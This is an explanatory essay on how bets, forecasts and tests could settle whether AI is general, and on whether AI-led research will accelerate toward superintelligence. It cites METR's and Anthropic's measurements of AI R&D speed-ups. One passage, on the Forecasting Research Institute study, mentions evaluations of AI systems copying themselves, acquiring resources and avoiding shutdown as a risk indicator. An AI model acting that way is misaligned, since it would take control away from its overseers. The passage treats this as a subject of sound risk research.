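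Task 10 originally covered arbitrary proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that build on existing libraries of computer-checked mathematics. They suggested a test on 20 papers from different fields, in which the system must get all 20 right. A system that succeeds with 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time, and one that succeeds with 99% would pass 82%. The Navier–Stokes proof is impressive evidence, but it is only one proof, and the suggested test requires success on 20 papers.

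For task 6, the Riemann proof was far longer than 10,000 lines, and a computer has checked all of it. But an expert guided the work, and the task requires a written specification or a non-expert user. The proof also used a large existing library, and the task rules out merely joining existing code.

Task 9 may be the hardest to judge. Claude had Alpöge's guidance on the Riemann hypothesis, and Marcus says he has heard of no new concepts in the proof. Most of OpenAI's October results needed only one prompt, so they better fit the condition about human involvement. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and solving a problem does not always change how people think about a subject. Cost could also matter, since the Navier–Stokes search used 880,000 agent-hours (10,000 agents for 88 hours) and exceeded $1 million if each agent-hour cost more than about $1.14.

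Brundage can win only if AI achieves at least one of tasks 7, 8 and 9, even if it achieves all the others. This helps explain why the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance in January 2025. On a related question, forecasters gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. The second question allows two more years, but most of the difference probably comes from how many achievements each question requires.

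### A sceptic who conceded early

In March 2025, Litt made a bet with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Litt would pay $750 if, by 2030, AI could produce number theory papers on its own that he judged as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Otherwise Besiroglu would pay $250. At these odds, the bet made financial sense for Litt only if he thought his chance of losing was below 25%.

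Litt conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI published its solutions to ten open problems. He said that AI had not yet met the condition but that he expected it to very soon. He was also the judge, so he could have refused to concede. His concession is a clear exception to the charge that sceptics retreat after each success.

His reasons also show that a failed prediction may not settle what the result means. Litt said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that he had expected a system that could write one *Annals* paper to be able to write any of them. Instead, the models do excellent work in a small part of mathematics. They still lack many human skills but compensate with superhuman ones, such as their knowledge of the literature. So Litt was wrong both about how soon AI would do important mathematics and about how much else it would be able to do by then.

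### The Turing test bet for 2029

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to charity, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. A committee of three, with one member from each side and a third in the middle, chooses three judges and three human participants. Each judge spends two hours exchanging typed messages with each of the three people and the computer, which makes 24 hours of interviews in total. The computer then has to pass two tests:

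- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

The second test makes a narrow pass harder. Suppose two of the three judges believe the computer is human, but all three rank the same person last and the computer just above that person. The computer passes the first test but fails the second, because it seemed more human than only one of the three people.

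Jones and Bergen's games lasted at most fifteen minutes. The bet requires two hours with each judge, which gives them time to check whether the candidate remembers earlier remarks, learns something new or contradicts itself. The committee can also choose judges who know the weaknesses of language models, and that knowledge was an advantage in the Finnish experiment.

Kurzweil has not tried to win the bet on weaker evidence. When people announced in 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, he found the program lacking. He expects dubious claims for a long time before a program really passes.

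The rules require at least three trials per session but leave the committee to decide how many the computer must pass. This matters because chance plays a large part in a single trial. If a program were indistinguishable from a person, and each judge picked one of the four candidates at random as the machine, the program would still fail the first test about 16% of the time. Kurzweil can also call for sessions before 2029 if he finds the money, which would give programs more chances to pass. A program with a 25% chance of passing each session would have a 76% chance of passing at least one in five.

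### How forecasting sites define AGI

Forecasting sites need a definition of AGI that their staff can use to settle a question, so they usually replace the term with a list of tests. One long-running question on Metaculus requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The forecast date depends on whichever ability comes last, and that could easily be assembling the car.

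Other questions use only a Turing test. These forecasts are from 2025, before Astra:

| Question | Forecast | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Will Kurzweil win the bet? (Manifold) | 60% | July 2025 |
| Will an AI pass the test in the bet before 2030? (Metaculus) | 85% | October 2025 |
| When will an AI pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test? (Metaculus) | May 2029 | October 2025 |
| When will AGI arrive, as defined by a high-quality Turing test? (Manifold) | 2032 | December 2025 |

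The first two questions are about the same bet, but Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* counts a win only if the Long Now Foundation announces it, so traders also have to consider whether anyone will organize and pay for a proper session. Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, drew 525 forecasters, compared with 63 traders on Manifold. The 25-point difference may therefore reflect the participants and the wording more than expectations about AI.

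Manifold's *AGI When?* supplies the date for the large clock on the site's AI page. If a system passed a suitable test next year, the market would pay the traders who chose that year, even if most researchers denied that AGI had arrived. Forecasters also distinguish passing a Turing test from reaching AGI. On a question listed alongside Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), 41 forecasters expected AGI to follow about 1.3 years after a system passes a weaker Turing test. Conversely, a system that most people accept as an AGI could fail such a test because it is bad at pretending to be human.

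Forecasts with clear criteria can still be badly wrong. In July 2026, forecasters expected somebody to settle the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and a week before Alpöge and Claude's proof, they expected it in 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters rarely update their numbers, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

Claude was even further off. Asked about a 40-day window, it gave the proof a 0.05% chance and said any estimate above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. The probability for 40 days would have been about 0.8% if the forecasters' median was nine years away and the chance of a proof was the same every day. After the proof, a prediction market's probability that somebody would settle P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks that this was an overreaction but that the original 5% was too low.

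### A search for questions that would change minds

A bet settles who was right about an event, but the event may not be the one that matters most to either side. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find better questions by having opponents work together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which dealt with the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That is a different question from whether AI is general.

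The 22 participants were split into a concerned group of AI experts and a sceptical group made up mainly of people with excellent forecasting records. They discussed the risk and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. Neither group moved much towards the other, and the final median estimates were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point.

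One reason is that the groups disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%. They also disagreed more generally about how quickly the world changes and how much evidence an unusual claim needs.

People can also interpret a test in the same way and still disagree afterwards, because they started from different probabilities. Suppose both groups agree that a certain finding is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The finding would raise the sceptics' probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and the concerned group's from 20% to about 71%. Both groups would have updated correctly, but the gap between them would have grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70. To bring the sceptics up to the concerned group's original 20%, the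 finding would have to be about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. The same can happen with tests for AGI.

In 2025 the institute started a larger panel of experts that follows AI over several years. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked members what share of the panel would eventually say that each description came closest to what happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. With this method, the judges are known in advance, but members are predicting experts' opinions, and the experts may still disagree about what happened.

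### Proposed tests that nobody has run on Astra

In September 2026 the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. For the first two in its table, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built the machine. The society's list also includes the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and a test in which a robot attends university. The society noted that Astra had not been tested directly on several proposed aspects of general intelligence.

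A long list of tests that nobody has given Astra is not evidence against its generality, but it does show how much of the September argument relied on a few measurements. People with different definitions of AGI would keep disagreeing even after a system crossed the threshold. Their disagreement therefore doesn't support Huxiu's inference that AGI has not arrived, which assumes that the argument should end at that point. Toby Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test, because of the word "general".

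### What would make a test decisive

A useful test needs a written standard, a fixed set-up and a judge whom both sides accept before anyone sees the result. A system's chance of passing must also depend on whether it has general intelligence. A bet doesn't guarantee this, because two people can bet on an event that they both think has nothing to do with general intelligence. Both sides should also write down what they would conclude from a pass and from a failure.

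| Requirement | Marcus and Brundage | Kurzweil and Kapor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard stated in advance | yes, with some later clarifications | yes |
| Different chances with and without general intelligence | yes, since both men call eight successes strong evidence | yes, if judges probe for more than a human manner |
| Fixed set-up | partly: cost limits, but no set number of films, games or briefs | mostly: fixed interviews, but no set number of trials to pass |
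| Accepted judge | a panel that both must agree on | judges chosen by a committee with both sides on it |
| Agreed meaning of a pass | strong evidence of generality | human-level intelligence |
| Agreed meaning of a failure | none | none |

The parties to each bet have not agreed on what a failure would mean. Marcus and Brundage describe only four of their ten tasks as things that ordinary adults can do, so nearly everyone would fall short of the required eight. A system that completed seven by the end of 2027 would also fall short, but it would have done far more than most people can. They could still fix this by saying now what they would conclude from four, five, six or seven successes. They could also give the same tasks to a group of well-educated adults and compare the scores.

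The two-hour Turing test has a similar problem, because a system could know and reason as well as a person but still be unable to hide that it is a machine. If a system fails, the judges should therefore record how they identified it. Forgetting the start of the conversation would be evidence of a missing ability, while answering too quickly or knowing too many languages would not.

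## How evidence about general intelligence differs from evidence about superintelligence

Judges can settle a bet about AGI by testing an existing system, whereas the claim that superintelligence will follow is a forecast about systems nobody has built. Many of the researchers who first worked under the name AGI made this forecast. One of them, Ben Goertzel, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". That is a good reason to think higher levels are possible, but it doesn't show that anyone will reach them soon.

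The argument that they will usually has four steps:

- AI systems can do AI research.
- Their work makes AI progress faster overall.
- No bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power, ends the speed-up early.
- Ability keeps growing until it is far above the human level, instead of levelling off near it.

Suppose somebody gives these four steps probabilities of 80%, 80%, 60% and 70%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all four hold is then about 27%. If new tests proved beyond doubt that AI can do AI research, that would rise only to 34%, because the other three steps would still be as uncertain. The total probability of superintelligence could be higher, since people might also build it without much help from AI.

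### Accepting one claim and rejecting the other

Breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas's examples of the calculator and the early language models show. A system's current breadth and level are also weak evidence of how fast its successors will improve. People can therefore accept a claim about general intelligence and reject one about superintelligence, or the reverse.

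Someone could agree with Agüera y Arcas that the language models of 2023 were already AGI and still doubt that superintelligence will follow, because those models could discuss almost any subject but could not do original AI research. Someone else might call GPT-6 Astra an AGI and think it is good at research, but expect the pace of data centre construction to limit progress.

Someone can also consistently deny that AGI has arrived and expect superintelligence soon. Gary Marcus suspects that the systems behind the recent proofs are good mainly at problems with checkable answers. If designing better neural networks is one of those problems, a system with this weakness could still help build a much more capable successor. A system that forgets everything between sessions doesn't meet the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, but it might do useful AI research with notes. Cooking in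 an unfamiliar kitchen is a reasonable test of generality, but a system could fail it and still improve a training program.

### A simple model of AI-driven growth

Whether AI research by AI would lead to runaway growth depends on how hard further progress is. A simple formula shows how:

rate of progress = A^p × R^q

- A is the level of technique, such as how much a developer can achieve with a fixed amount of computation.
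- R is the research effort.
- p describes how the current level of technique affects further progress. If p is 1, constant effort improves A by the same percentage every year. If p is lower, each further percentage gain is harder, for example because researchers have already found the easy ideas.
- q describes how much extra effort helps. If q is 1, twice the effort makes progress twice as fast. If q is 0.5, it makes progress only 41% faster, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.

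While people do the research, research effort (R) depends mainly on hiring. If AI does it, better technique (A) also increases research effort. In the simplest case R equals A, so the rate of progress is A^(p+q). Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(p+q−1). As A grows, this percentage rises if p + q is more than 1, stays constant if it equals 1, and falls if it is less than 1.

The table shows how many months each doubling of A would take if q = 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

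| Who does the research | p | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| AI | 1 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| A fixed number of people | 0 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| AI | 0 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |

In the second row p + q is 1.5, and the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That is impossible, so something would have to stop the growth, but the formula does not show when. In the last row p + q is 0.5. AI shortens the fourth doubling from 96 months to 34, but each doubling still takes longer than the one before. Evidence that AI speeds up research therefore does not by itself show that growth will run away.

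Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Suppose labour and computation for experiments are equally important, so that R is the square root of their product. If AI supplies the labour but computation stays fixed, R grows only with the square root of A, and the condition for accelerating growth becomes p + q/2 > 1. With p and q both at 0.6, growth would speed up if computation grew as fast as labour (0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2) and slow down if computation stayed fixed (0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9).

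### Observations that would measure p and q

To measure q, a company could give randomly chosen research teams twice as many AI agents and twice as much computation. If those teams made progress 41% faster, q would be about 0.5.

Estimates of the effect of labour alone differ widely. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research interprets this as roughly a fortyfold gain, considers that far too high, and guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. In the formula, a fortyfold gain corresponds to a q of 0.19 for labour, and a fivefold gain to 0.43.

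To measure p, a company would have to keep research effort constant for several years and see whether the percentage growth in technique fell. No company is likely to do this, but past data can help. Suppose technique improved sixfold every year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates for recent algorithms, and research effort had to double every year to sustain that pace. If AI then took over the research, progress would accelerate only if a sixfold improvement in technique more than doubled the effort that AI could supply. Researchers could not determine this from the historical data and would have to compare how much useful research an older and a newer model do with the same computing budget.

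METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months, and that significant disagreement remains. Small differences in p and q are enough to produce it.

### How much AI research Claude does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies track how much of their AI research is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff did them, and a separate Claude model rated each kind of task on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, a person gives a general instruction and supervises while the AI does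 most of the work.

By this measure Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

This is good evidence that AI can do part of the research, though Claude graded its own contribution. It is weaker evidence that research has become faster. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, projects would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with the other tasks, or lower because someone has to check its work.

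The hardest part of research to automate may be deciding what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal experiment that compared Claude's choices with researchers' choices at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researchers' judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. The experiment would have been more informative if Anthropic had tried both choices when they differed and recorded which worked better.

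### Whether AI research has become faster

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this question. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the study.

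| Measurement | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. But progress has sped up before for reasons other than AI-led research. Epoch AI found that growth in its capabilities index nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

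Outsiders cannot check METR's guess about the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR writes that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". One reason to take the result seriously is that it surprised people close to the study. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast.

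Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold. Overall progress depends on training computation as well as technique, so doubling its pace requires technique to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computation for experiments are equally important, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain.

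Such reports may overstate the benefit of AI. In a survey by METR (2026), people who use AI tools estimated that they worked three times as fast, but that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Controlled trials could provide better figures, but they have become hard to run. METR found that many programmers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trials would underestimate its benefit.

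Cotra also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single doubling of the pace is not enough to tell whether it will compound, because progress speeds up when AI starts to contribute a lot of research effort, whether p + q is above or below 1. After that, the percentage growth rate should keep rising if the sum is above 1, but fall back as ideas become harder to find if it is below 1. Several more years of measurements like METR's could distinguish the two cases, as long as the analysis accounts for changes in hiring and computation.

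Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, set in advance, is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has crossed this threshold, while Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" it. Crossing it would support the claim that AI speeds up research, but would not show that this will lead to superintelligence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

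### Google DeepMind's two statements

In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the laboratory. It also found that AI was automating parts of the research but people remained involved. On November 29, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

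The apparent contradiction comes partly from two different uses of the term "recursive self-improvement". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and says this has not happened yet. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps researchers design, train and debug new models. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

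Both of Google DeepMind's statements can also be true in the growth model. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI to keep the same pace. AI would then be a major factor in the laboratory's progress, even though that progress would not be accelerating.

Kavukcuoglu also cited the faster release schedule. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but they were versions of one generation with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the number of launches is weak evidence about the pace of research. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from an assessment of this exact question, although AI may have begun to help more in the following weeks.

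### Computation and other bottlenecks

Computation is the most obvious bottleneck. Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score on its internal index to more computation and organizational investment. Even Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent progress, calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Algorithms and computation are hard to separate, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require computation.

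METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The finding also covers only one year. A company can reassign chips from customers to research within weeks, but it needs years to build new power stations and chip factories.

Even without a bottleneck, some tasks leave more room than others for improvement above the human level. Most adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better. Go turned out to leave a great deal of room. Nobody knows how much there is in managing a company or predicting an election, where chance may limit even the best possible judgement.

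### What AlphaGo Zero showed

DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at Go after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. The result became evidence in a long argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson over "foom", their word for a sudden, enormous growth in the abilities of a single AI system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already published the argument as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

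Hanson doubted that one system could overtake the rest of the world. He expected broad ability to require much accumulated knowledge and many specialized components, which companies throughout the economy would develop. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence against this view. DeepMind had made the program simpler than its predecessors and discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries, yet it played better than they did. In about two years, without any AI that improved itself, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human.

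Hanson replied that computer science had already produced many simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as programs that sort lists. None had come close to AGI, and one more such tool was little evidence either way. He thought the complexity of the most broadly capable systems would be better evidence.

AlphaGo Zero somewhat favours Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. Hanson's view allowed for powerful simple tools, but made it less likely that a program would improve by discarding so much human knowledge. The evidence is weak because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate unlimited practice.

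The systems that Hanson wanted to examine now exist, and they partly support each side. Leading language models can do a wide range of tasks with one basic kind of network, which is simpler than Hanson expected. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, they learned from a huge amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. Several companies also have models with similar scores, so no laboratory has a large lead yet.

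Yudkowsky acknowledged that "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI". The program was evidence about how fast abilities can grow and how far they can exceed the human level, but not about whether any machine was general. A robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would be good evidence of breadth, but almost no evidence about whether AI research was about to speed up.

### The Riemann proof as a warning sign

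Yudkowsky made a similar argument in November 2026, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, he added that the things a developer can definitely test include "make AI better at making AI", and he therefore treated the proof as a warning of dangerously advanced AI.

Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the uranium would not be an immediate danger, but the same production line might soon enrich it further. The comparison assumes part of what it is meant to show. Engineers know that the same centrifuges can enrich 15% uranium further, and they can calculate how much work that takes. Nobody can yet make a similar calculation for the step from proving theorems to improving AI.

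The main counter-argument is that success in fields where answers are easy to check need not carry over to other fields. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

Computers can check only some AI research. A computer can measure whether a new program trains a network faster, but not whether the question behind an experiment was sensible. GPT-6 Astra failed at this kind of judgment when it mistook a flaw in its own pilot experiment for a discovery. Tests in AI research can also be slow and expensive. A computer can check each line of a proof quickly and at little expense, but the only sure way to learn whether a training method works for the largest models is to train one with it. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest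 for improvements that researchers can test on small networks and then apply to large ones.

A warning sign can be fairly weak evidence even if people named it in advance. Suppose someone thought in 2020 that AI had a 10% chance of proving the hypothesis by 2026 if it was about to transform AI research, and a 5% chance if it was going to excel only at mathematics. The proof would be surprising either way, but it would only double the odds of the first, more dangerous possibility.

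Researchers could learn more by testing whether an AI can predict which methods will work at full size, an ability that AI research needs and formal mathematics does not. Before training a large model, a company could ask both the AI and its own researchers which of two methods under consideration will work better. After enough of these comparisons, the company would know whether the AI's judgement extends to questions that are expensive to test. An AI that predicted well would also reduce the number of experiments the company had to run, making a shortage of computation less of an obstacle.
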